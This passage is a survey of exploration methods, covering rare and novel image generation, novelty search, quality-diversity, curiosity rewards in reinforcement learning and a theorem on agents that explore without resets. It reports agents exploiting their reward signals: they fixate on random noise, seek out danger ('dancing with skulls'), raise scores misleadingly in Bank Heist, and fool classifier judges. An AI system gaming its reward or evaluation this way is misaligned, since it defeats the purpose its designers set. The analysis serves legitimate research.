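*Boost-and-Skip* (Um, Kim and Ye, 2025) drops guidance. It starts from noise with a variance above the usual 1, which makes unusual starting points more common, and skips the earliest steps, which would otherwise erase the difference. The fresh noise added at each remaining step helps correct errors introduced by the unusual starting point. The paper's tests of different variances show that quality can collapse suddenly.

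| Variance of the starting noise | FID to rare real images | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.41 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 51.47 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 23.56 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 219.21 | 0.05 |

As the variance rises to 4, the generated images as a group move closer to real rare images, but a growing share of them resemble no real image. At a variance of 9, hardly any resemble a real image. A developer who tuned only for FID would therefore choose 4, the last setting tested before this collapse.

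Boost-and-Skip needs no extra classifiers. Um, Kim and Ye estimate that building the classifiers for the two earlier guided methods takes more than 16 days on one GPU, about as long as Sehwag and colleagues' guidance saves when generating 5,000 of the hardest images. Um and colleagues also tested the rare images as training data. Adding 50,000 of them to the training set of a face-attribute classifier raised its accuracy from 89.8% to 90.2%, while adding 50,000 ordinary generated faces lowered it to 89.7%. The gain is small, but the test doesn't depend on a measure of realism.

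Singh, Verma and Ojha (2026), in *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models*, use one existing classifier at each step to push the noisy image away from its class and pull the model's prediction of the finished image toward that class. A stronger push raised recall and worsened FID. With push and pull both set to 0.5, FID was substantially better than with Sehwag and colleagues' method, and recall was slightly lower. Beyond a threshold, increasing either strength made the images less varied and less realistic.

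With text-to-image models, the prompt partly determines what counts as rare. *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization* (2024) looks for unusual images that fit an ordinary prompt by adjusting a few added tokens without changing the user's words. *ADAPT* (2026) deals with prompts that are themselves rare, such as a smiling raccoon with horns, a beard and spots. These prompts already specify the unusual content, and the difficulty is getting the model to follow them.

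### From rare images to new ones

Other methods aim to generate things that may not exist in the data, such as a new kind of pet. In *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, a vision-language model identifies what the emerging image resembles at each step. The sampler adds that label, such as "cat", to a list of things to avoid. This raises the time per image from 22 seconds to 35. The table gives scores from GPT-4 models for 400 images of pets, plants, garments and vehicles. Validity means the image still shows the requested kind of thing.

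| Method | Novelty | Validity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.065 | 1.000 |
| Prompt asking for something creative | 0.230 | 0.933 |
| Fixed list of 28 common types to avoid | 0.100 | 0.828 |
| Growing list, best version | 0.401 | 0.917 |
| Only the latest answer, no list | 0.060 | 0.875 |

The fixed list lowered validity and gained little novelty, perhaps because most of its entries were unrelated to the image being generated. When the method kept no memory of earlier answers, novelty was no higher than with a plain prompt, because the image could drift from cat to dog and back to cat. When GPT-4o classified 100 pet images made with the full method, it could not match about 87% of them to a known type. A deformed cat might be just as hard to classify, so the novelty score means little without the validity score.

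*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* trains a model directly to produce improbable images. For a prompt such as "a photo of a vehicle", the method draws 5,000 image embeddings, compresses each from 768 numbers to 50, and fits a Gaussian to them. It then fine-tunes the model to produce embeddings with low probability under that Gaussian. In one test, the researchers switched off every safeguard and had people rate pictures of aliens generated at different points in training. Creativity ratings rose from 1 to about 4 out of 5 and then fell to 0.

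*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* presents this rise and fall as support for the theory that people prefer moderate novelty. But a rating of 0 meant that the picture no longer showed the subject, so the fall reflects a loss of content. The ratings can't show whether people would dislike a very strange alien that was still clearly an alien.

### Novelty search

The growing list of things to avoid closely resembles the archive in novelty search, an evolutionary method. Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate designs, keeps the best, copies them with small random changes and repeats. "Best" normally means closest to a goal, which can mislead the search. If a robot in a maze scores for being near the exit, evolution may settle on robots that drive into the wall beside the exit, because the route out first leads away from it. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman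 and Stanley (2011) removed the goal from the score and selected for novelty alone.

The designer first chooses a behaviour description, a short list of numbers that summarises what a candidate did. For the maze robot it could be the position where the robot stopped. The algorithm also keeps an archive of earlier behaviours. A candidate's novelty is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

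ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* explains that the neighbours μ₁ to μ_k come from both the archive and the current population. Suppose k is 3 and earlier robots stopped at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A robot that stops at (1, 1) scores 1.14, and one that stops at (3, 4) scores 4.57. Evolution copies the second robot even if it is farther from the exit. Once several robots have stopped near (3, 4), another robot that stops there scores little, and the search moves to other places.

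Lehman and Stanley report that novelty search found better solutions than goal-based search in a deceptive maze and in a task where a two-legged robot had to learn to walk. They argue that novelty search is feasible because many designs produce the same behaviour. Thousands of different controllers that spin on the spot all end where they started, so they count as one behaviour in the archive. They also argue that simple behaviours soon run out, so the search has to find more complex ones.

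Both arguments fail if the description is the raw pixels of an image. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. If each number is randomly 0 or 1, two such images of static differ in about half of the numbers, and the distance between them is √6,144, or about 78. This distance hardly varies, so a new image of static would be about 77 away from even its closest match among a million archived ones. A photograph that differs from its nearest neighbours by 0.2 in every number scores only 22. People can't tell one image of static from another, but in pixel space each is new, and the supply is practically endless. When simple pictures run out, static therefore replaces them.

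A better description discards differences that don't matter. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (2021) describes a system that learns such a description while evolving spaceships for arcade games. After each round of search, the system trains a network to compress the designs found so far. The next round measures distance in the compressed space, so designs that counted as different in one round may no longer do so in the next.

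### Minimal criteria and archives of elites

Even in a sensible space, many novel candidates are useless. Minimal criteria novelty search therefore lets candidates reproduce only if they meet a basic requirement, and ranks those that do by novelty. In two maze experiments, it found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or goal-based search. The requirement has to be loose enough for some early candidates to meet it, but it doesn't need to describe the goal.

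Quality-diversity algorithms also compare candidates on quality, but only with others of the same kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced. The user picks the features that should vary, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible combinations into a grid of niches. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Pick a stored design and change it slightly.
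2. Measure the new design's features to find its niche.
3. Score its quality.
4. Store it if the niche is empty or if it beats the design already there.

Each niche thus holds its "elite", the best design of that kind found so far. Tall robots compete only with other tall robots, so selection preserves variety. A design is kept for its novelty only when it is the first in its niche, and a better one can later replace it. This method requires many quality tests. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018), in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*, tried to reduce that number by using what elites have in common. They argue that high-performing designs often share much of their underlying description even when they behave very differently, so they occupy a small part of the space of possible designs.

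### When a classifier judges the images

Applying MAP-Elites to pictures requires scoring millions of images for quality. *Innovation Engines* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) scored them with a neural network trained to recognise objects in photographs. Each object category is a niche, and its elite is the image that the network most confidently assigns to that category. The images come from small networks that compute each pixel's colour from its position, which favours smooth and symmetrical shapes over static. A follow-up evolved 3D objects that were interesting and often recognisable.

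In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, the same three researchers (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) searched for images that such a classifier would label with high confidence. They used either evolution or gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that raises the score. They found images that people could not recognise at all but that the classifier labelled with 99.99% confidence, including white static that it labelled a lion.

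A search guided by a classifier's confidence can find either a recognisable object or a meaningless pattern. Clune told the magazine Nautilus that he didn't think anyone had a good explanation for the failures. One likely factor is that the classifier learned only to choose among categories of real photographs and was never trained to reject an image that belonged to none of them. The search makes this worse because keeping the highest-scoring image in every niche also selects for the classifier's largest errors.

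Newer systems have the same weakness. ConceptLab, a method for inventing objects, optimises a prompt so that the image-text model CLIP places the result near "cup" but far from known kinds of cup. In the comparison in *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation*, ConceptLab had the highest CLIP score of the creative methods (0.270), but some of its cups had no cavity and some of its sofas had no seat.

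*Creative Image Generation with Diffusion Models* uses CLIP to check that the image stays close to the prompt, and a separate multimodal language model to check every 25 steps that it still shows the subject. The run ends if the image fails this second check. When the researchers removed the second check from a run on "fruit", the subject turned into a human figure decorated with small fruit, which still passed the CLIP check. Training never optimises the image against the second check, so that check may be less likely to pass an image that has lost its subject.

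Neither judge prevents uninteresting novelty, though. When asked for creative handbags, the system first lowered the probability of its images by changing the background, much as Sehwag and colleagues' sampler had done. The bags themselves changed only after the researchers marked those results as a region to avoid.

How long the images stay coherent also depends on which parts of the system the search can alter. When the researchers optimised the image embedding directly, the images quickly degraded. The images stayed coherent for longer when the search changed a word in the prompt or a small set of added network weights, because every change still had to pass through a model that had learned to produce plausible images.

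## Curiosity rewards and the attraction of random noise

Novelty search compares each new behaviour with an archive of old ones, while curiosity rewards in reinforcement learning use a predictor. As the agent acts, it trains a second network, the world model, to predict its next observation. The agent receives an intrinsic reward (one that its own learning process computes) when the prediction is wrong. Predictions tend to be worst in unfamiliar places, so the reward draws the agent there. It also draws the agent toward anything random, because random events stay unpredictable however often the agent sees them.

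### Rewarding prediction errors

Given an observation x_t and an action a_t, the world model f predicts the next observation, and the reward is the squared error:

r_t = ‖f(x_t, a_t) − x_{t+1}‖²

A more general curiosity reward is the surprisal, −log p(x_{t+1} | x_t, a_t), which is also the loss in imitation training. The world model is trained to lower it, while the policy is trained to raise it by seeking out observations that the model can't yet predict.

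Curiosity is most useful when the task reward is rare. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used a nine-room map from the game Doom, where the agent scored 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. From the farthest starting room, the best route took about 350 steps. An agent without curiosity never found the vest from there, but in two of three runs a curious agent learned to find it every time.

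Curiosity can also produce skilled play without any task reward. In Super Mario Bros., Pathak and colleagues' agent crossed more than 30% of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies, perhaps because dying early limits how much of the game it sees. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents outscored random play in 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on how the world model represented the screen. The researchers suggest this is because game designers place new sights along the path to success. Other environments may not be designed this way, and in a few games the curious agent did worse than random play.

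### Ignoring what the agent cannot affect

An agent rewarded for errors in predicting raw pixels can get stuck even without a random screen. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. The position of each leaf is too hard to predict, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching. They divide the causes of change in an observation into things the agent controls, things it can't control but that affect it (such as another driver's car), and things it can't control that don't affect it (such as the leaves), which curiosity should ignore.

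Their method converts each observation x into a feature vector φ(x). The network that computes φ trains on a separate problem: given the features before and after a step, it has to name the action that the agent took. These are called inverse-dynamics features because the network works backward from the outcome to the action. Leaves don't help to identify the action, so the network has no incentive to encode them. The world model then predicts the next feature vector, φ̂, and the reward is

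r_t = (η/2) ‖φ̂(x_{t+1}) − φ(x_{t+1})‖²

where η sets the scale.

To test this, the researchers replaced 40% of the Doom image with white noise. The agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score when starting in a room 270 steps from the vest. An agent that predicted pixels solved the task without the noise but struggled when the noise was present. However, inverse-dynamics features can discard too much. Another driver's car may reveal nothing about the agent's own last action, so the training doesn't guarantee that the features include the car.

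### Why predictions fail

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four sources of prediction error:

1. **Too little data.** The model has seen few similar examples.
2. **True randomness.** The outcome varies even when everything the model could know is the same.
3. **A limited model.** The model lacks necessary information or is too simple for the pattern.
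4. **Imperfect learning.** Training fails to find the best predictor that the model could represent.

A shortage of data is the only sign that the agent could learn something by revisiting a state. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar point with a standard formula in which expected squared error is the sum of noise, squared bias and variance. Noise is the randomness of the outcome, bias comes from a model that is wrong even on average, and variance is the part that more data can reduce. A curious agent should seek variance, but it observes only the total error.

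Suppose a screen shows one of 100 images at random at each step. Even a perfect model assigns each image a probability of 0.01, so an agent rewarded for surprisal receives log 100, or 4.6 nats, at every step. A corridor whose next view the model predicts with 99% probability yields 0.01 nats. With a perfect model, the average curiosity reward equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent seeks out the most random event it can find. A predictable pattern can also keep producing reward if the model is too weak to learn it.

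### The noisy TV

Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about a curious agent in front of a screen of static. Burda and colleagues tested this in their large-scale study, using a 3D maze of nine rooms with a reward of 1 in the room farthest from the start. An agent without curiosity never found the goal, while curious agents typically learned to reach it every time. They then added a TV to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some runs still reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

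One of the agents in this test used inverse-dynamics features, which had worked in Doom despite white noise. That noise was always in view and unrelated to the agent's actions. The TV, however, changes channel because of an action, so the change helps to identify that action and training favors features that encode it. The agent can also choose how often to trigger the change.

Burda and colleagues did not see agents get stuck on random noise in their ordinary games, but Mavor-Parker and colleagues saw this happen in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, and the banks move to new random places each time the car leaves and re-enters. A curious agent repeatedly crossed the edge of the maze while dropping dynamite, whose explosions were also hard to predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered much less of the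 maze, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

### Subtracting the estimated randomness

Mavor-Parker and colleagues' remedy is to estimate the randomness and deduct it. Their world model outputs a prediction and a variance σ² for each pixel. Its training loss includes the squared error divided by σ², plus log σ². A high variance reduces the first term but raises the second, and the best value is the average squared error. The intrinsic reward is the average over pixels of

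(error)² − ησ²

With η = 1 and an accurate variance, a random pixel earns nothing on average.

The researchers tested this in Mario and Space Invaders, with an extra action that replaced the next frame with random photographs. Their agent outperformed agents that used pixel error, inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation. Without the photographs, the last two did better. The test used η = 2, which makes the expected reward for well-modelled noise negative, so the agent had an incentive to avoid the photographs rather than just ignore them.

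The variance estimate can also include error that comes from the model's lack of data. This is part of why the error is high in a new place, and nothing in the loss reliably separates that part from true randomness. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, which a curious agent is supposed to explore.

### Paying for progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed another remedy in 1991, which rewards improvement in prediction instead of prediction error. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) defines this learning progress as the log probability of an outcome under the updated model minus its log probability under the old one. Pure noise should yield no reward, because no update improves the prediction of noise.

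The simplest measure of progress, the drop in error on the same observation after an update, lacks this property. Suppose a model predicts 0.5 for a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The coin lands heads, so the squared error is 0.25. The update moves the prediction a fifth of the way toward the result, to 0.6, and the error on that same flip falls to 0.16. The agent earns a reward of 0.09 for progress, but the expected error on the next flip has risen from 0.25 to 0.26. If the next flip is tails, the agent earns another reward for moving the prediction back.

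Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, avoid this by measuring errors on observations that the model hasn't yet trained on. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, works as follows:

1. After each action, measure the log of the world model's mean squared error on the new observation.
2. Use a second network, the error model, to estimate the average log error of the previous version of the world model in the same situation.
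3. Set the reward to the estimated old error minus the measured current error.
4. Every N steps, update the world model on stored observations and the error model on recent errors.

For the coin, an accurate error model predicts the current world model's average error. Individual flips can still earn small positive or negative rewards, but these average about zero.

Hou and colleagues prove, under assumptions that include Gaussian noise, that an idealised version of the reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, the KL divergence between the model's beliefs after and before seeing the data. They call the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but they prove only a lower bound, so a less informative observation can still receive a higher reward than a more informative one.

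They also compared methods on a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. In the noisy version, an extra control freezes the car and returns random numbers as the observation. The table shows the share of possible position and speed combinations that each agent visited.

| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
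| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated variance | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Progress monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but three of the other rewards in the full comparison covered more than 89% without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because there were only five runs and its results varied widely. Disagreement resists noise because models that have all learned the average outcome make the same prediction, but it requires training several models.

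The results were similar in a 3D maze with 2,176 places to visit. Progress monitoring reached the most places when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when an idle action returned a random photograph (1,340), while a method based on novelty within each episode reached the most without noise. On Atari games, progress monitoring had the highest score in four of six settings. Noise reduced its Space Invaders score by 3.9%, while the method that scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

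Rewarding learning progress requires comparing two versions of a model. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* points out that this is difficult for models that learn from their input without changing their weights. Calculating learning progress requires the model's error on transitions it has already seen, and the paper shows that the ordinary prediction errors of such a model don't provide this in general.

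### When a progress reward does worse than chance

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested the simple version of learning progress on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 binary pixels, while each cell in the right half shows a new random pattern at every visit. The agent starts on the random side of the border, and the world model learns to predict the pattern in each cell. The table gives the model's error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs. Guessing 0.5 for every pixel would give an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07.

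| Intrinsic reward | Error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 | 43% |
| Curiosity-Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Curiosity-Critic with the true noise level | 1.74 | 95% |

The agent that sought prediction errors learned nothing useful. The agent rewarded for one-step progress, which measures improvement on the observation that caused the update, did much better but still ended worse than one that moved randomly. It also spent less time among the learnable cells, which is consistent with the coin example. Random movement does well here because the grid has no walls and the agent starts next to the learnable half. The ranges of the individual runs also overlap, so the result doesn't show that one-step progress is worse than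 random movement in general.

Bhaskara and Wang attribute the visit-count agent's poor result to time wasted on random cells. But that agent spent more of its time in the learnable half than the randomly moving agent did, and still ended with more than twice the error, so something else must have contributed.

One method rewards the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain after training. A small network, the critic, learns this estimate from the errors left after each update, which averages out the randomness of single observations. A cell's remaining error is easier to predict than its pattern, and on random cells the critic came within 5% of the true noise level by step 400. The estimate also includes errors that a limited model can't remove, so the method subtracts those from the reward too.

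If the critic underestimates the noise in a cell, the agent keeps returning and collects the data that corrects the estimate. An overestimate isn't corrected this way, because the agent loses its reason to visit. The critic can still learn from similar cells, but the method has so far been tested only on this grid.

Random network distillation uses a different remedy, a deterministic target. Its fixed network always gives the same output for the same observation, but the observation itself may be random. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the method's final error was 2.22 when its input was the agent's position and 6.84 when its input was the pattern on the screen, because each random pattern was a new input.

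### Counting visits

Count-based bonuses need no predictions. They usually shrink as 1/√N, like the historical bonus for answers to mathematics problems, but here N counts visits to a state or the times the agent has taken an action there. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains the square root as a form of optimism. Uncertainty about an average shrinks roughly as 1/√N, and the bonus favors rarely visited options because they may be better than current estimates suggest.

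Count-based bonuses can handle some randomness. When an agent flips a coin repeatedly, for example, the bonus for seeing each side shrinks. In *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the advantage of a count-based bonus over random network distillation grew as a grid world became more random. But if a screen keeps showing new images, every count stays low and the bonus stays high. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) reports a milder failure with a ball that changed colour at random after a particular action. When training also reset the visit counts, agents with count-based rewards chose that action much more often.

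A count-based bonus can favour a random display even when the display has only a few outcomes and the agent already knows their probabilities. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove this with a small example. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. The agent's first move permanently selects one of two modes:

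- **Inspection** reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank.
- **Play** skips that answer and keeps the display on. At every other step, the display shows a digit that depends on the agent's button press and a colour that depends on a fair coin flip.

In both modes, the steps in between show whether the alarm is ringing. Inspection is the better way to explore because an agent that inspects can simulate the display it missed by flipping coins. An agent that plays can't recover the missing answer at any fixed time, since a silent alarm might still ring later.

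Suppose an observation earns 1/√(N+1), where N is the number of times the agent has seen it before. Seeing the same thing n times then earns 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is roughly 2√n. A blank display and a silent alarm count as the same observation. Over 64 steps, the totals are:

| Mode | What the agent sees | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | At least 62 blanks or silences, at most 2 other observations | At most 16.4 |
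| Play, always pressing the same button | About 31 silences, about 16 displays of each colour, and the opening observation | More than 23 on average |

Even if every coin flip gave the same colour, the total bonus from play would be nearly 20. Over H steps, the total grows as about 2√H for inspection and about 3.4√H for play, so the gap widens with time. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the expected bonus skips inspection. The bonus for each colour shrinks toward zero, as intended, but the bonus for another blank is smaller still, so the display still gives the larger bonus.

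The proof concerns perfect optimisers and a choice the agent can't reverse. An agent that could inspect first and play later might do both. The preference also disappears over an infinite run, where every policy has an infinite total reward and an average reward of zero.

Rewarding surprisal has the same flaw on this machine, because each coin flip is worth one bit however well the agent knows the odds. In any finite run, or when later rewards are discounted, rewarding information gain about the alarm favours inspection. In an infinite run without discounting, both modes yield the same two bits on average, so the preference disappears.

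The way a reward measures learning also affects which options it favours. In another of Viteri and colleagues' examples, one option reveals four unknown bits at once, and a second reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. One reward adds up the absolute changes in the agent's beliefs about the 16 possibilities. Learning all four bits at once earns 1.875, while each separate bit earns 1, for a total of 3. This reward therefore favours the second option, even though it is slower and reveals less. Information gain favours the first option, which earns 4 bits compared with 3 for the second.

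### Which remedies work against which noise

| Reward | Works against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | Noise unrelated to the agent's actions | Noise that an action triggers |
| Error minus estimated variance | Triggered photographs in Mario and Space Invaders | Triggered noise in the hill-climbing task |
| Error on a deterministic target | Randomness in what follows a familiar observation | A stream of new images |
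| Visit counts | Randomness with few outcomes, if other places still offer new sights | A stream of new images, or a known random display when the alternative is blank |
| One-step progress | Part of the pull of random cells | Chance improvements on those cells |
| Progress against an average error | Random walls and triggered noise | No tested noise, though rivals often explore more without noise |
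| Information gain | A known random display, over finite runs | Problems too large for tracking beliefs exactly |

Rewards based on an average error have the best record against noise, but most of the evidence comes from games and small simulated worlds with artificial noise. Researchers have also measured success differently. Hou and colleagues mostly counted places visited, while Bhaskara and Wang measured what the world model had learned. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) argues for the second approach and proposes judging a curiosity reward by how well the resulting world model supports later tasks. The choice of measure matters because, on Bhaskara and Wang's grid, rewards based on visit counts spread the agent's visits widely but still produced a poor model.

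## Novelty bonuses and dangerous states

A curiosity reward depends on how unfamiliar a state is, not on how harmful it might be. The reward is high whether a state is unfamiliar because the agent has never reached it or because the agent usually dies soon after arriving. The best-known example of an agent drawn to danger comes from Atari games, where the agent was trained with a bonus called random network distillation.

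### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues introduced the method in 2018. It has four steps:

1. Create a target network with random weights and never train it. It converts each observation x into a vector f(x). The vector has no meaning, but the same observation always gives the same vector.
2. Create a second network, the predictor, which outputs its own vector f̂(x).
3. Train the predictor on the observations that the agent collects, so that the squared error ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖² falls.
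4. Give the agent that error as a bonus i_t on top of the task reward e_t, for a total of r_t = e_t + i_t.

The predictor becomes accurate on observations like those it has trained on and stays inaccurate elsewhere. Burda and colleagues checked this by training predictors on images of handwritten zeros mixed with a varying number of examples of another digit. The error on new images of that digit fell as the number of examples rose. A perfect optimiser could reproduce the target network exactly, which would remove the bonus everywhere, but ordinary training didn't generalise that far.

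The main test was Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player collects keys and avoids deadly obstacles. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even with the best play. The table compares average final scores in six games with sparse rewards. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The third column shows scores for a variant that predicts what comes next, as curiosity methods usually do, instead of predicting the random target.

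| Game | Random network distillation | Next-step prediction bonus | PPO without a bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

The previous best score on Montezuma's Revenge without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 3,700. The best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and even agents that received only the bonus consistently found more than half. The next-step bonus did worse than no bonus in this game. Its agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms because the test setup repeated some actions at random, a natural case of the noisy-TV problem. Random network distillation made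 little difference in Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!.

In *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mahankali, Hong and colleagues had agents pursue randomly chosen goals instead of novelty, and found that this worked better on average than bonuses. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps the bonus but draws the target network's output from a normal distribution, to correct inconsistencies in the size of the original bonus.

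### Dancing with skulls

Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often stayed near things that could kill it. In Montezuma's Revenge it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues call this "dancing with skulls" and saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!. They suggest that dangerous states are rare in the agent's past experience because they are hard to reach. An agent can stand in a safe room for hundreds of steps, which gives the predictor plenty to train on, but a close encounter with a skull lasts a moment and may end the game. The prediction error therefore falls slowly in dangerous states.

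This explanation is plausible but untested. It is based on watching the agent play, and other causes could produce the same behaviour. For example, a moving skull creates many combinations of positions, which might keep the error high even if the skull were harmless. The researchers also matched spikes in the bonus to events in one game. Four spikes coincided with losing a life, eight with narrowly escaping an enemy, three with passing a difficult obstacle and two with picking up an object. So danger was a large source of novelty in that game, though not the only one.

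Rewarding curiosity does not always lead an agent into danger, and much depends on what the agent loses by dying. Pathak and colleagues' Mario agent, for example, learned to dodge enemies with no reward except curiosity.

In most game-playing setups, reward after "game over" counts as zero, so an agent that dies loses all the bonuses it could still have earned. Burda and colleagues argue that this makes a curious agent too cautious, because a player who dies can start again and keep exploring. They therefore counted future bonuses across "game over", as if all the games were one long game.

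A made-up example shows how much this can reduce an agent's loss from dying. Suppose an agent discounts future bonuses by 1% per step and expects a bonus of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 100. After a restart, it would spend 50 steps in familiar rooms, receiving 0.5 per step, before returning to 1 per step. Dying then reduces the total by 100 if bonuses stop at "game over", but by only about 20 if they continue. Suppose also that a jump has a 50% chance of killing the agent and otherwise adds 30 to the total. The jump lowers the total by 35 on average if bonuses stop at "game over" and raises it by about 5 if they continue.

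Burda and colleagues counted bonuses across games but task reward only within the current game. Otherwise, an agent could have collected a reward near the start, died on purpose and repeated the cycle. They trained separate estimates of future task reward and future bonus and added them, so an agent that died still lost any task reward it expected in the rest of the game. Counting bonuses across games increased the number of rooms explored but left the average score about the same.

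This trade is sensible in a simulator, where an agent that dies loses only the time needed to replay the early rooms. It would be wrong for a robot that can be damaged or hurt someone, because the harm can't be undone.

### A theorem about trying everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that explores thoroughly in a world without resets. At each step the agent picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The environment can follow any probabilities that a computer program could calculate. The value V of a policy is its expected future reward, discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

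The theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that, in every such environment,

V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0 with probability 1

where V^π is the value of the agent's policy and V* is the value of the best possible policy from the agent's present position. In one respect this is undemanding. An agent that has fallen into a permanent trap counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there.

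The theorem also requires the No Heaven assumption, that the value can't approach 1 in the real environment. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time forever. Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent.

An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering a recognisable type of situation in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They concede that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself, but argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its capacity before it became unable to destroy itself.

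The proof first shows that the agent must try every plan again and again. Suppose the agent would carry out a certain plan only five times, even though the situation for it keeps recurring. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent completes the plan a sixth time, and then give the maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the sixth attempt, so its experience is the same in both environments. But in the second one it keeps passing up a chance of permanent maximum reward, and the No Heaven assumption ensures that it is earning less than that. Its shortfall therefore never vanishes, which contradicts the requirement that it become optimal in every computable environment. For plans with several steps, the proof applies this argument one step at a time.

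If each attempt at a plan has at least an ε chance of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound is about 37% after 1,000 attempts and 0.005% after 10,000.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents whose shortfall approaches zero only when averaged over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of time steps.

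The theorem has no timescale, so it doesn't show that an agent will come to harm within any particular period. It also doesn't cover practical agents such as those that use random network distillation, because they have no guarantee of becoming optimal in every computable environment. An agent with a weaker guarantee can stop exploring. The researchers' example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward given its beliefs about all computable environments. They illustrate its behaviour with a simplified case:

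- One action always gives a reward of 0.5.
- The other gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, but there is a 50% chance that it gives 0 forever.

With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls below 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying the action. Stopping avoids the theorem's conclusion but doesn't make the agent safe, since its beliefs may still lead it to try something fatal before it stops.

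Caution alone can't make exploration safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a choice between two actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing about the actions can't guarantee that it will pick the right one. A safe explorer therefore needs outside information, such as advice from a mentor or a policy already known to be safe.

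### Leaving exploration to a mentor

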